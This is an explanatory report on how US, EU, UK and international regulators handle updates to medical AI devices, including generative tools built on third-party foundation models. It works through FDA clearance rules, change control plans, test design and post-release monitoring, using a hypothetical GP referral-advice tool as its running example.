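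## What must makers of medical AI do today when they change it?

A company that sells AI as a medical device needs a regulator's permission before releasing some kinds of update. It must also test and record the changes that need no permission. OpenAI, by contrast, could decide for itself when to release its GPT-4o update and when to withdraw it.

### When a software change needs a new FDA clearance

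Many devices reach the US market through a 510(k), a notification in which the maker shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. If the FDA agrees, it clears the device in its current form. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, this system is based on the expectation that a device will stay largely the same after clearance, as most hardware does, but AI often changes.

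A maker needs a new 510(k) before selling a changed device if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it is a major change to the intended use. The maker is the first to judge whether a change meets either condition, and the FDA's *Deciding When to Submit a 510(k) for a Software Change* (2017) offers four questions to guide that judgement.

| Question about the change | If the answer is yes |
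|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? | Record it; a new 510(k) is unlikely to be necessary |
| Does it only bring the software back to its cleared specification? | Record it; a new 510(k) is unlikely to be necessary |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm that existing safeguards don't control, or call for a new or different safeguard against such harm? | A new 510(k) is likely to be necessary |
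| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | A new 510(k) is likely to be necessary |

If all four answers are no, the maker records its reasoning and can release the change without asking the FDA.

A change that improves a tool can also require a new 510(k). The referral-advice vendor would probably need one if it changed its tool to catch many more urgent cases. The FDA accepts that makers often can't estimate how likely a software fault is to cause harm. When they can't, they should judge the risk by severity alone. A change that might remove steroids from the advice on giant cell arteritis would therefore count as serious, no matter how rarely that happened.

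If a maker's risk assessment finds that a change could significantly affect safety, the maker must submit even when every test goes well. If the maker decides that it need not submit and routine tests then produce unexpected results, it has to go through the questions again and may find that it must submit.

The maker should compare each new version with the one in its latest clearance, not with the previous release. Small changes can therefore add up to one that needs a new 510(k), which gives some protection against bio-creep. That protection is loose because the FDA has set no numerical threshold for "significantly".

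One of the FDA's hypothetical examples is similar to moving an urgency cut-off. A surgical robot stops when the readings from its position sensors differ by more than a set amount. The maker loosens that limit to reduce false stops and concludes from its own analysis that the new limit is safe. The FDA still advises submitting a new 510(k), because the limit protects patients from serious harm.

In another example, which is closer to an omission, the maker of a brain-activity monitor removes a measurement from the display after a survey finds that customers don't use it. The FDA sees no new risk in the removal, so the maker moves on to the next question. The same reasoning would not suit the referral-advice tool, because a GP may not notice that a page of advice lacks a recommendation, whereas doctors can see that a measurement has gone from a monitor.

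Even when a change needs no new 510(k), the maker has to test it, approve it and keep records that FDA inspectors can ask to see. But the FDA doesn't routinely review those tests before release. If the maker measured only average accuracy, a rise in omissions could go unnoticed by both the maker and the FDA.

### How a predetermined change control plan works

Congress created an alternative in December 2022, when it added section 515C to the main US law on medical devices. A maker can now ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which lets it carry out specified changes later without a new application. The process has four steps:

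1. The maker writes down the changes it intends to make, how it will test each one, and what could go wrong.
2. It submits the plan as part of an application to sell the device, and the FDA reviews the two together.
3. When the maker is ready to make a planned change, it develops and tests the new version by the methods in the plan.
4. If the new version passes, the maker updates the device's labelling, informs users and releases it. If it fails, the maker records the failure and does not release the change.

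The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan have three parts. The first describes the planned changes. The second, the modification protocol, sets out how the maker will develop, test and release them. The third, the impact assessment, weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. The 2025 reissue of this guidance, which the law firm Knobbe Martens dates to 18 August, recommends the same three parts.

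The protocol has four components. The examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Component | What the maker should describe | Example for the referral-advice tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data | How it will collect new cases, settle the right answers, represent different patient groups and keep test cases away from developers | Specialists list the urgent actions for each case; the hidden cases come from clinics that supplied no training data |
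| Retraining | What triggers it, which parts of the model may change, and how to stop the model from merely memorising its training cases | The vendor retrains after every 5,000 new referrals but keeps the same type of model |
| Performance tests | The measures, pass marks, statistical methods and number of cases, with checks on high-risk groups | Omitted urgent actions may rise by less than 1 percentage point, overall and among people over 75 |
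| Updates | How it will install the new version, inform users, monitor results and, where possible, restore the old version | Clinics receive the new omission rate before the switch |

In its 2024 text, the FDA asks makers how they will keep a gain in one area, such as sensitivity, from causing an unacceptable loss in another, such as specificity. This is the closest the FDA comes in that text to asking about an error profile. But it has set no general limit on the loss, so the protection depends on the measures and margins in each plan.

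The FDA also advises makers to test a new version against both the original device and the latest version. A similar rule, which adds tests against the versions in between, prevented most bio-creep in simulations by Feng, Emerson and Simon.

In a hypothetical example of a good pass mark, software in an intensive care unit sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable, and the maker wants to retrain it to reduce false alarms. The plan requires false alarms to fall significantly and sensitivity to stay within a set margin of the original device's. A version that reduced false alarms by missing more unstable patients would fail.

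The FDA also asks how the maker will track wrong diagnoses after release if they do not meet the definition of an adverse event. It also asks whether the maker will rerun earlier patients' data through the new version and tell users if the results differ in a clinically meaningful way. For the referral-advice tool, the rerun could reveal patients for whom the old version had missed an urgent action.

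#### The limits of a plan

The FDA recommends that the plan cover a small number of specific changes that the maker can test. These can include retraining on new data, accepting images from another make of scanner, or adapting the device to a group of patients within the population it already serves, but they must stay within the device's intended use. In the intensive care example, the retrained software turns out to predict instability before it begins. The maker cannot advertise this without a new submission, because the plan included no tests of predictions.

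The guidance is advice, so a maker can propose another approach. But once the FDA has authorised a plan, the maker has to follow it. Releasing a significant change outside the plan would generally break the law, and the FDA could seize the device or seek a court order. The maker may repeat a failed test only if it finds that the failure was unrelated to the plan. Changing the plan usually requires a new submission to the FDA.

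### Would an authorised plan catch a rise in one kind of error?

On 27 March 2026, the FDA cleared version 2.0.0 of Contour ProtégéAI+, together with a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) (FDA, 2026). GE HealthCare (2026) announced the clearance on 4 June. The software, made by MIM Software, outlines organs on medical scans, partly to help staff plan radiotherapy. Trained professionals must review its outlines and correct them where necessary.

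The plan covers five kinds of change:

- new models for CT or MR scans
- new models for cone-beam CT, a type of scan, from three particular radiotherapy machines
- retraining on better data
- retraining on a network design that the FDA has already cleared
- applying existing CT models to scans from those three machines

After retraining, the outline of each organ or other structure must pass at least two of three tests.

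| Test | Pass mark after retraining |
|---|---|
| Distance | The average gap between the software's outline and the reference outline is below 3 mm, and the result is not inferior to the latest release |
| Overlap | The Dice score exceeds a threshold based on earlier published results, and is not inferior to the latest release |
| User rating | Clinical users give an average of at least 3 out of 5 |

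A score of 3 means that the outline needs minor edits but still saves time over drawing it from scratch. MIM Software must also check how much redrawing the model as a whole requires, compare the outlines with clinical guidelines, and analyse results by age, sex, scanner and other groups.

One strength of the plan is that it tests each structure separately, so better outlines of the bladder can't hide worse outlines of the rectum. Its subgroup checks can also find problems that an average would hide. In the tests for the 2026 clearance, for example, the model for the male pelvis did worse on female patients, for whom the company provides a different model.

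But the numerical tests would not reliably catch a change in the type of error. An outline can be too large and include healthy tissue outside the organ, or too small and leave part of the organ out. The Dice score treats both as a loss of overlap:

Dice = 2 × shared volume / (volume of the software's outline + volume of the reference outline)

Suppose a round organ has a volume of 100 cm³. The old version's outline contains the whole organ and 25 cm³ of surrounding tissue. The retrained version's outline contains 80 cm³ of the organ and no surrounding tissue.

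| | Old version | Retrained version |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the organ left out | 0 cm³ | 20 cm³ |
| Surrounding tissue included | 25 cm³ | 0 cm³ |
| Dice score | 2 × 100 / (125 + 100) = 0.89 | 2 × 80 / (80 + 100) = 0.89 |
| Average distance, if the outlines share a centre | 2.2 mm | 2.1 mm |

The retrained version would score the same as the old one on overlap and slightly better on distance. Yet if staff used the outline to protect the organ from radiation, a fifth of the organ would now lie outside the protected area. Staff could not detect the change from the amount of redrawing either, because nearly the whole outline was wrong before and after.

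Clinical users might notice and give the outline a low rating, but it needs only two passes out of three. This happened with one structure in the tests for the 2026 clearance, which used a similar rule. Users gave the software's outline of the optic chiasm, where the nerves from the two eyes cross, an average rating of only 2.6. It still passed because its overlap and distance scores were not inferior to those of an older outlining method. Staff must correct the outline before use, so the low rating does not show that it was unsafe, but they would have had more to correct than the pass mark allows.

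The remaining safeguard, the company's own comparison with clinical guidelines, could catch outlines that had become too small, but the public summary gives no pass mark for it. A separate limit on how much of each organ the software may leave out would address the problem directly.

The plan also compares retrained models only with the latest release, although the FDA's guidance recommends comparing them with the original as well. The fixed 3 mm limit and the overlap threshold partly make up for this, because they don't loosen from one release to the next.

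Some test samples may be too small to show a decline. For the 2026 clearance, the company reported in its subgroup analysis that every structure with at least three samples was clinically non-inferior. Three scans could reveal a large fault, but not a modest rise in errors for one group of patients.

MIM Software's customers are better off than the GPs who rely on the imaginary tool. The company will tell them when an update is available and send release notes with any cautions it has discovered, so they can decide whether to install it.

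#### Separate pass marks for missed disease and false alarms

Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease, has already been updated under its plan. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*, the new version had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original. The developers tested it on patients who were not in the training data and checked that its results for subgroups were not inferior to the previous version's.

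Separate targets make it much harder for an update to reduce false alarms by missing more disease. This could still happen if the previous version comfortably exceeded its sensitivity target, because the new version could fall to the target and still pass. Comparing subgroup results with those of the previous version reduces this risk. The same approach would suit the referral-advice tool's urgent referrals, but its written advice would also need a limit on omitted actions.

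### Few devices have a plan

Most makers of medical AI don't use predetermined change control plans (PCCPs). *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek of the Washington University School of Medicine and colleagues found a plan for 43 (5.4%) of the 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Makers of the other devices must follow the ordinary rules, under which they judge whether each change needs a new submission.

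Outsiders can't always see what is in a plan. Dabek and colleagues looked for four elements and found all of them for 72% of the plans: a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a way of notifying users. Among the plans that explained how users would be notified, 70% relied at least partly on changes to the labelling or instructions, and 30% included direct correspondence. A doctor who had read the instructions once might therefore not learn of an update.

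The researchers say the low use of plans may be a missed opportunity to improve devices, and that the barriers have not been identified. One barrier may be the work required at the start, because a maker has to design the tests for a change before it builds the new version. It also may not know what it will want to change in two years.

### What regulators have agreed internationally

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), in which regulators from several countries work to align their rules, has adopted a common description of these plans. IMDRF's *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026), also known as N90, covers all medical device software, not just AI. It sets out five principles:

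- **Focused and bounded:** the plan covers specific changes within the original intended use.
- **Risk-based:** the maker manages the risks of each change within its existing safety procedures.
- **Evidence-based:** evidence throughout the product's life shows that the benefits still outweigh the risks.
- **Transparent:** users know how the software performs before and after a change.
- **Total product lifecycle:** the maker keeps taking account of new data and users' experience, from development through to use.

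A plan contains a description of the changes, a change plan and an impact assessment, which are nearly the same three elements as in the FDA's. The pass marks in the change plan should be numerical, statistically sound, clinically meaningful and suited to the risk.

To catch silent changes, the maker should show that the software meets its new specification and still meets any other requirements the change might affect. If the referral-advice vendor retrained its tool to give better advice on skin lesions, it would also have to check the tool's advice on urgent headaches if the retraining could alter it. With a language model, it usually could, so testing only skin lesions would not be enough.

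The IMDRF also expects the plan to include a way to block the release of any change that fails its pass marks. But N90 creates no legal duties. Each country decides whether to accept such plans, and countries differ over which changes need permission. A vendor could therefore be allowed to install an update in American clinics while still awaiting approval elsewhere.

### The European Union and the United Kingdom

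European makers have to consider both the Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which governs medical devices in general, and the AI Act, which adds requirements for high-risk AI systems, including many medical ones. Under both, a conformity assessment checks whether a product meets the law. For all but the lowest-risk devices, this usually involves a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has designated for the task.

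The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification", broadly a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's purpose. The Act exempts changes that the provider defined in advance and included in its technical documentation. This resembles a PCCP, but as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes, the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. A maker can't be sure that describing a planned change as "retraining on new patient data" would be precise enough.

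The MDR has no direct equivalent of a "substantial modification". European guidance on significant changes, MDCG 2020-3, applies only to devices that still rely on older certificates during the move to the MDR. For other devices, makers manage changes through their quality systems, under the supervision of notified bodies. The same update could therefore count as a substantial modification under the AI Act while the maker handles it differently under the MDR.

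Under the AI Act's original timetable, the high-risk requirements apply to medical devices from 2 August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a later date. Under either timetable, makers do not yet have to repeat the AI Act's assessment when they update a device, so for now the MDR determines what they must do before release.

In Great Britain, the Medical Devices Regulations 2002 require a device to meet basic standards of safety and performance, and it must still meet them after an update. In 2023, the British regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), published joint principles for PCCPs with the FDA and Health Canada. Under these principles, makers should define planned changes clearly and in a way that others can verify. The principles are not law, so following them does not give a maker the exemption that section 515C provides in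 the United States.

### Two updates to the referral-advice tool

Suppose the FDA has cleared the referral-advice tool through a 510(k), without a PCCP. The vendor is considering two updates. One adds "keep the advice brief" to the system prompt, and the other replaces the foundation model with a newer one. The table applies the FDA's four questions to each.

| Question | Reworded prompt | New foundation model |
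|---|---|---|
| Does it only strengthen cybersecurity? | No | No |
| Does it only restore the cleared specification? | No | No |
| Does it create or alter a risk of serious harm without adequate safeguards? | Possibly, because shorter advice may omit an urgent action | Probably, because any part of the advice may change |
| Could it significantly affect clinical performance? | Possibly | Yes |
| New 510(k)? | Depends on the vendor's risk assessment | Very likely |

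#### The reworded prompt

The FDA wrote the four questions in 2017, before products like this existed. A revised prompt eliminated major omissions in one of Tortus AI's tests, so another could plausibly add them, though a vendor might regard three or four extra words as a minor edit.

The vendor could reasonably argue that the GP, who reads all the advice, is a safeguard against visible mistakes such as a wrong dose, but this argument is weak for omissions. A careful vendor would therefore treat the new instruction as a possible cause of serious harm and submit a new 510(k), while a less careful one might record it as a change of style. The FDA would probably learn of that decision only if it inspected the records or investigated an injury.

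A PCCP could make this simpler. The vendor might ask for permission to reword instructions about length and layout, but not those about urgent actions. Each new prompt would have to pass the whole test suite, with separate limits on omissions and needless referrals. The FDA's guidance does not list prompts among the types of change that may suit a plan, so the vendor should first ask the agency, which offers such advice before a formal submission.

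#### The new foundation model

The need for a new 510(k) is much clearer when the vendor replaces the model. The FDA warns that completely rewriting a device's core algorithm may require one even if the claimed performance and the risks stay the same. Switching to a different foundation model is at least as large a change, since the vendor doesn't know in detail how either model works.

A PCCP would probably not solve the problem. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* notes that a plan does not give blanket permission to replace a model. The vendor would also struggle to write one, because it could specify its own tests in advance but could not describe the training data or methods of a model that the AI company had not yet built. Nor could it be sure that the new model had not been trained on its test cases, unless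 it had kept them private.

The AI company's timetable makes this harder. The vendor might get only six months' notice that the old model will be retired. In that time, it would have to choose a replacement, adapt its prompt, run the tests, have clinicians check the results, prepare a submission and wait for the FDA's decision. The vendor is not allowed to sell the changed device until the FDA clears it, so if the old model is retired before then, the vendor would have to withdraw the tool.

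Some vendors might not know they had an update to assess. The FDA expects makers to know which versions of other companies' software their devices contain. A vendor that uses a pinned model can name the version, but one that relies on a model router learns which model responded only afterwards, when the GP may already have acted on the answer.

In Europe, the vendor would have to handle the same replacement through its quality system and its notified body under the MDR. Once the AI Act's requirements apply, the vendor could try to include future models in its first conformity assessment, but a phrase such as "any later model from the same company" would barely describe what will change. In the United States, the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in 2026, but for now vendors have to apply rules that the agency wrote mainly for software whose makers control the model.

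## How could regulators require re-validation of generative medical AI?

Re-validation means showing, to a regulator's standard, that a changed product is still safe and effective for its intended use. The FDA is considering what this should involve when the product relies on another company's generative model. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until 19 October. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. The FDA says the paper changes no policy and does not address whether the agency already has the legal powers it would need.

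Formal rules could be years away. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, reports that the FDA published a discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but key guidance came years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions. The first PCCPs appeared as early as 2020, before Congress had authorised them.

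The FDA also has few products to learn from. MedTech Dive, a trade news site, reports that no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, cites one narrow product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. The product can hold a conversation but follows a fixed protocol underneath.

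### The risk grid

The FDA is considering a grid with two axes. The first is what a function does and how independently it does it, and the second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) describes four positions on the first axis: neutral information, information that directs someone to act, action under a professional's supervision, and fully autonomous action. On the second axis, prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even with similar supervision.

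The referral-advice tool would probably count as directing action, with severe consequences if it is wrong. The FDA is also considering whether a tool is riskier when used by generalists, such as GPs, who may be less able than specialists to spot a mistake. Careful wording might not lower the rating. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA says that advice can direct action without words like "recommend" or "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this.

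An update can therefore move a product on the grid without changing its stated purpose. If the old model wrote "giant cell arteritis is possible" and the new one writes "start steroids today", the advice has become more directive, but also better for the patient. A higher position on the grid is a reason for stricter testing and doesn't show that the update is harmful.

Vendors cannot yet use the grid to work out what testing to do. Covington notes that the FDA has not specified how much scrutiny would apply in each region, or how the regions relate to the three legal classes of medical device.

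### Repeating the original tests

The FDA compares its proposed approach to how doctors qualify. A product would first undergo benchmark tests of its safety, clinical skill and reliability across different conditions. Its maker would then confirm the results in realistic use, with methods ranging from testing on past cases and shadow deployment to a prospective study. In a passage quoted by Innolitics, the FDA says it would assess "the final user-facing device, as configured", rather than the foundation model alone.

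The maker could use these first results as a baseline, then repeat the same tests after a change to the model, prompt, retrieval source or filters. This would suit the referral-advice tool, because a test of the finished product can catch a fault whichever part causes it. The FDA is also interested in both missed and needless escalation. If each had its own pass mark, the tests could expose a stricter urgency cut-off.

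The FDA would expect graders to be independent of both the product's maker and the foundation model's developer. Innolitics quotes a line that extends this expectation to LLM judges, so the referral-advice vendor could not rely on a judge from the company that supplies its model.

#### What should count as a pass?

A device's pass marks should come from its design inputs, the written requirements for what it must do. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target* on the FDA Law Blog, objects that although the FDA acknowledges that generative products give varied answers and may keep changing, it does not discuss how makers should write these requirements for them. Lenz says this question should arguably come before any discussion of risk or testing.

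The objection is serious because repeating a poor test misses the same errors again. If the referral-advice tool's original requirement was "at least 90% accurate", update A would pass again despite doubling the omitted urgent actions. A test can check a more specific requirement, such as "recommend same-day steroids whenever the case suggests giant cell arteritis". Specialists can write such requirements for known dangers, as the action lists in NOHARM show, but they cannot list everything a GP might ask.

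### Monitoring after release

Wilson Sonsini, another law firm, describes three kinds of monitoring that the FDA is considering:

- repeating the benchmark tests on a schedule and after events such as a change of model
- having independent clinicians grade samples of real inputs and outputs
- watching for drift, a gradual change in performance as the patients, data or model change

The sample determines how quickly a clinicians' review could find a rise in omissions. Suppose the referral-advice tool used to omit an urgent action for 2% of patients, and an update raises this to 4%. In a random sample of 400 answers, clinicians would expect to find 8 omissions at the old rate and 16 at the new one. If 13 or more omissions triggered an alarm, the review would catch the rise about 80% of the time, and would give a false alarm about 6% of the time if the rate had not changed. If two clinicians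 each spent ten minutes on every answer, the review would take them about 133 hours in total.

At 50 answers a month, they would need eight months to grade that sample. Grading all 400 soon after the update would take the same number of hours but could reveal the problem within weeks. A regulator that requires clinician review should therefore tie much of it to updates rather than spread it evenly over the year.

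However, random samples often miss rare dangers. If one patient in 2,000 has suspected giant cell arteritis, a sample of 400 would contain no such patient about 82% of the time. The fixed test suite therefore has to cover these rare cases.

### When another company changes the model

The FDA also asks how device makers should detect and assess changes to a foundation model they do not control. It acknowledged in a paper for its digital health advisers that such models may not themselves be medical devices. The agency can hold the referral-advice vendor responsible for the finished tool, but it may have no direct authority over the AI company whose update changed the tool.

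Contracts are one possible remedy. Hall Render advises companies to review their terms on versions, notice of updates, audits and contingency plans. But a small vendor may have little power to negotiate them, and a promise of notice doesn't help if the AI company considers a change too minor to mention.

The vendor can also look for changes itself. In October 2024, Innolitics asked the FDA whether rerunning a performance test every night would be enough to detect unexpected changes to a cloud provider's model. A small nightly test would be too noisy to measure a 2-point rise in omissions. But a new model may also change the length, format or wording of many answers, which is easier to detect. The vendor could therefore run the whole suite whenever the nightly test shows an unexplained change.

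#### Foundation model master files

The FDA already lets companies file confidential information that other companies can cite in their applications. It is considering a similar system for foundation models. An AI company could voluntarily submit a master file describing a model's design, the sources of its training data, known failures, results for different patient groups, safety filters and commitments about updates. With the AI company's permission, a vendor using the model could cite the file in its own application, and FDA reviewers could read details that the vendor never sees.

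A master file would help most when many products use the same model, because the FDA could examine the shared information once. It might also reveal, for example, that a new model is known to leave out warnings in long answers. But the file would not authorise the model for any medical use. The vendor would still have to prove its own tool was safe, because the file could not show how the new model responds to the vendor's prompt and guidelines.

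The FDA recognises that AI companies have "limited incentive to disclose" this information, as quoted by Innolitics. Innolitics thinks a file could help an AI company attract medical customers, which is plausible if those customers bring in enough revenue. Even then, the file would be of little use after an update unless the company kept a separate, current entry for each version.

### Four possible duties when the model changes

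According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the FDA is considering a range of requirements for manufacturers that change a model, from keeping internal records to getting authorisation before releasing the change. Two intermediate options are notifying the FDA and users, and following a plan that the FDA has approved in advance.

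To compare them, suppose the vendor replaces the foundation model behind the referral-advice tool, which now serves 10,000 patients a month. In one scenario, the new model is worse and raises the share of patients with an omitted urgent action from 2% to 4%, which adds 200 omissions a month. In the other, the new model is a fix that lowers the rate from 4% to 2%, so each month of delay means 200 avoidable omissions. Assume, for illustration, that testing takes one month and that preparing an application and waiting for a decision takes four more.

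| Duty | Would it catch the rise in omissions? | Main cost | Wait for a needed fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep records | Only if the vendor chooses to measure omissions | Documentation | 1 month |
| Notify the regulator and clinics | Not reliably before release, but others would know to look for it | Writing and reading the notices | 1 month, or longer if the rule requires advance notice |
| Follow a pre-agreed plan | Yes, if the plan limits omissions and requires enough cases | Designing the tests and grading the answers | 1 month if the plan covers the change, otherwise 5 |
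| Obtain prior approval | Probably, if the regulator asks for omissions separately | Testing, an application and the regulator's time | 5 months |

#### Keeping records

This duty adds little cost for a vendor that already tests its updates, but the vendor decides what to measure. If it records only that accuracy stayed at 90%, and nobody notices the change in errors for a year, the tool will omit about 2,400 more urgent actions than the old model would have. Good records would still let investigators find out afterwards which patients received advice from the new model.

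#### Notification

A useful notice would give the date of the change and the rates of omissions and needless referrals before and after it. Clinics could then check urgent cases more carefully for a few weeks. The regulator could also compare notices from different vendors to find patterns that no vendor could see alone. For example, if three products moved to the same foundation model and all began to omit more urgent actions, the shared model would be a likely cause.

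But a GP who receives notices every few weeks may stop reading them. Notification also can't prevent a harmful release unless the regulator has the staff to read the results and the power to intervene.

#### A pre-agreed plan

The regulator approves a plan's tests and pass marks before the vendor chooses the new model. Innolitics described this to FDA advisers in 2024 as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved". With a 1-point margin on omissions, the vendor might need 3,140 cases. Two clinicians would spend about 1,050 hours in total grading them, so the vendor would probably use an LLM judge for most of them.

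Makers may struggle to specify changes to generative products fully enough for a PCCP, as Hall Render also notes. A regulator could approve the tests rather than the model, and let the vendor use any model that passes them. But a new model might make a kind of mistake that no test was designed to catch, so the plan should also require clinicians to read a sample of the model's full answers.

#### Prior approval

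Of the four duties, only prior approval requires someone outside the company to examine the results before patients are exposed. A reviewer can ask for a breakdown of omissions by severity even if the vendor reported only accuracy. However, if the new model is a needed fix, the extra four-month wait would result in 800 avoidable omissions. The delay could also encourage vendors to keep an old model with known faults.

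If the AI company retires the old model first, the remaining choice is between the new version and no tool. Wilson Sonsini reports that the FDA asks whether it should sometimes judge a product against the care patients would receive without it. That comparison could justify temporarily approving a model that is slightly worse than the old one but much better than no advice.

For this tool, a pre-agreed plan with compulsory notification seems the best default. Keeping records is not enough on its own, because the tool's omissions can lead to a patient going blind. The vendor would need prior approval if the new model failed a safety limit or the tool's purpose changed. Urgent fixes need a faster route, such as a limited release that the vendor reports to the regulator immediately.

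### Can monitoring replace evidence before approval?

The FDA asks whether it should accept more uncertainty about a product's benefits and risks before approval in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly supports this trade, arguing that a study before release examines one version in one group of patients, months before launch, at a cost that can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells services to these companies and would benefit from a larger market, but it is right that a study of last year's model provides little evidence about the one in use today.

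The value of monitoring depends on how fast it finds a problem. Return to the two scenarios for the referral-advice tool, and suppose that prior review stops every harmful model but delays every good one by four months. Without prior review, a harmful model stays in use for t months until monitoring detects it. If q is the chance that a new model is harmful, prior review prevents more omissions than it causes when:

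q × 200 × t > (1 − q) × 200 × 4, which simplifies to q > 4 / (t + 4)

If monitoring takes a year to find the problem, prior review is worthwhile when more than 25% of new models are harmful. If monitoring takes one month, the threshold rises to 80%. The calculation overstates the value of prior review, since real reviewers would miss some harmful updates. It also treats all omissions as equally serious, although some are worse than others.

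The trade therefore makes sense for fairly common errors that clinicians can measure within weeks. It is much harder to defend for rare errors that could blind or kill someone, because monitoring might detect the first one only after it has done harm. Vendors can check for many of these rare errors before release by writing test cases.

Lenz thinks the FDA may need new legal powers to carry out some of its ideas about monitoring. If it approved a product on weaker evidence and then could not enforce the monitoring, patients would lose the protection of stronger evidence without gaining that of monitoring. Lenz adds that earlier FDA guidance allowed monitoring to fill some gaps in the evidence, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice.

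In comments on an earlier FDA request, the device industry group AdvaMed opposed universal monitoring requirements, saying that existing quality rules were robust and that no single approach suited every device, Healthcare Dive reported. But the American Medical Association had recommended requiring ongoing validation, according to MedTech Dive. AdvaMed is right that an organ-outlining program and a referral tool need different measures, but regulators can vary the tests without letting each maker decide whether to test for omissions.

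### Who should set the tests, and who should answer for the results?

Patients, healthcare providers and device companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on the paper, according to *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026). Much of the dispute is about who would decide what counts as safe.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), a business federation whose members include device makers and foundation model providers, supports the two axes but not their use as an unofficial classification system. It wants objective criteria and worked examples for placing a product on the axes, and warns that abrupt boundaries would lead companies to design around them. The referral-advice vendor could do this by softening "refer today" to "referral may be appropriate". That might put the tool under lighter rules but make GPs less likely to act on its advice.

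The Chamber also objects to treating tools for patients as automatically riskier than tools for professionals. It argues that the risk depends on whether there are adequate safeguards before the output affects a clinical decision. This is reasonable for a tool that prepares questions for a future appointment, but less convincing for one that tells patients whether they need emergency care, because a patient it wrongly reassures may never reach a professional who could correct the mistake.

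The Chamber prefers tests of specific tasks to broad claims of "competency", so that the results show where a system is reliable, where it is not and what uncertainties remain. This is better suited to updates than the FDA's language, because an AI system can lose one skill overnight when a company replaces its language model, which does not usually happen to a doctor who has passed an exam. A list of results by task is also closer to an error profile than a single judgement that a product is competent.

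#### Developers or doctors?

Provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of generative AI medical devices. They argue that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it, Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*. This is largely right for a planned change of model, because the vendor, unlike a GP, can run both versions on the same cases.

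But hospitals cannot hand the whole task to the vendor. Only someone with access to local results could have noticed that the X-ray upgrade in Scotland had raised an AI reader's recall rate. A workable division would make the vendor responsible for testing each version and the hospital for reporting changes in its equipment, patients or results.

The American Hospital Association told the FDA in December 2025 that existing device rules did not yet fully account for hallucinations and model drift. Al-Faruque (2025), in *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*, reports that after an FDA meeting on generative AI in November 2024, AdvaMed considered the agency's powers sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted it to update its procedures.

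#### Separate rules for academic medical centres

Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, wants Congress to create a separate framework for AI models that academic medical centres develop and use themselves. According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, he argues that the law should neither treat these models as commercial devices nor leave them unregulated. Three experts interviewed by RAPS support the plan.

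When such a centre updates a model, it may control the training, have doctors who can grade the answers, and be able to follow what happens to its patients. It could correct a dangerous omission without waiting months for a decision. But the developers and graders might work for the same institution, and one hospital may see too few rare emergencies to measure a change. If the centre built its tool on a rented foundation model, it would face the same problem as the referral-advice vendor. Lighter rules would be easier to justify if centres had to share test cases and have outsiders check their results.

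### Plans in Britain and Europe

In October 2026 the British government accepted all 44 recommendations of an independent commission on the regulation of AI in healthcare. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a government announcement, describes the aim as more proportionate regulation throughout a product's life. The MHRA is trying out this approach in its AI Airlock, a programme for testing AI devices under the regulator's supervision.

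The MHRA's strategy to 2030 also includes tracing devices better and relying more on decisions by trusted foreign regulators, including the FDA. Tracing would help with silent changes if the records listed the software version as well as the product name. Relying on foreign decisions could shorten the wait for a fix, but only if it covered updates as well as first approvals. Otherwise, American clinics could receive a corrected version of the referral-advice tool while British clinics kept using the faulty one.

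The European Commission's proposal to postpone the AI Act's high-risk requirements would also postpone the duty to repeat a conformity assessment after a substantial modification.

### Tools outside device law

US medical device law excludes some software that supports a professional's decisions, partly depending on whether the professional can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Arnold & Porter notes that the discussion paper leaves the FDA's policy on such software unchanged. If the referral-advice tool qualified for this exclusion, its vendor could replace the model without re-validation by the FDA. The independent-review test works poorly for omissions, because a GP cannot review the basis for advice that the tool leaves out.

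Hospitals and health services could fill part of the gap by approving a named version of a product rather than the product itself, and requiring new test results on omissions before accepting another version. This needs no new law, and a large buyer could demand evidence that a single GP could not. The buyer would have to run some test cases itself and keep them hidden from the vendor, which could otherwise learn to pass a familiar test.

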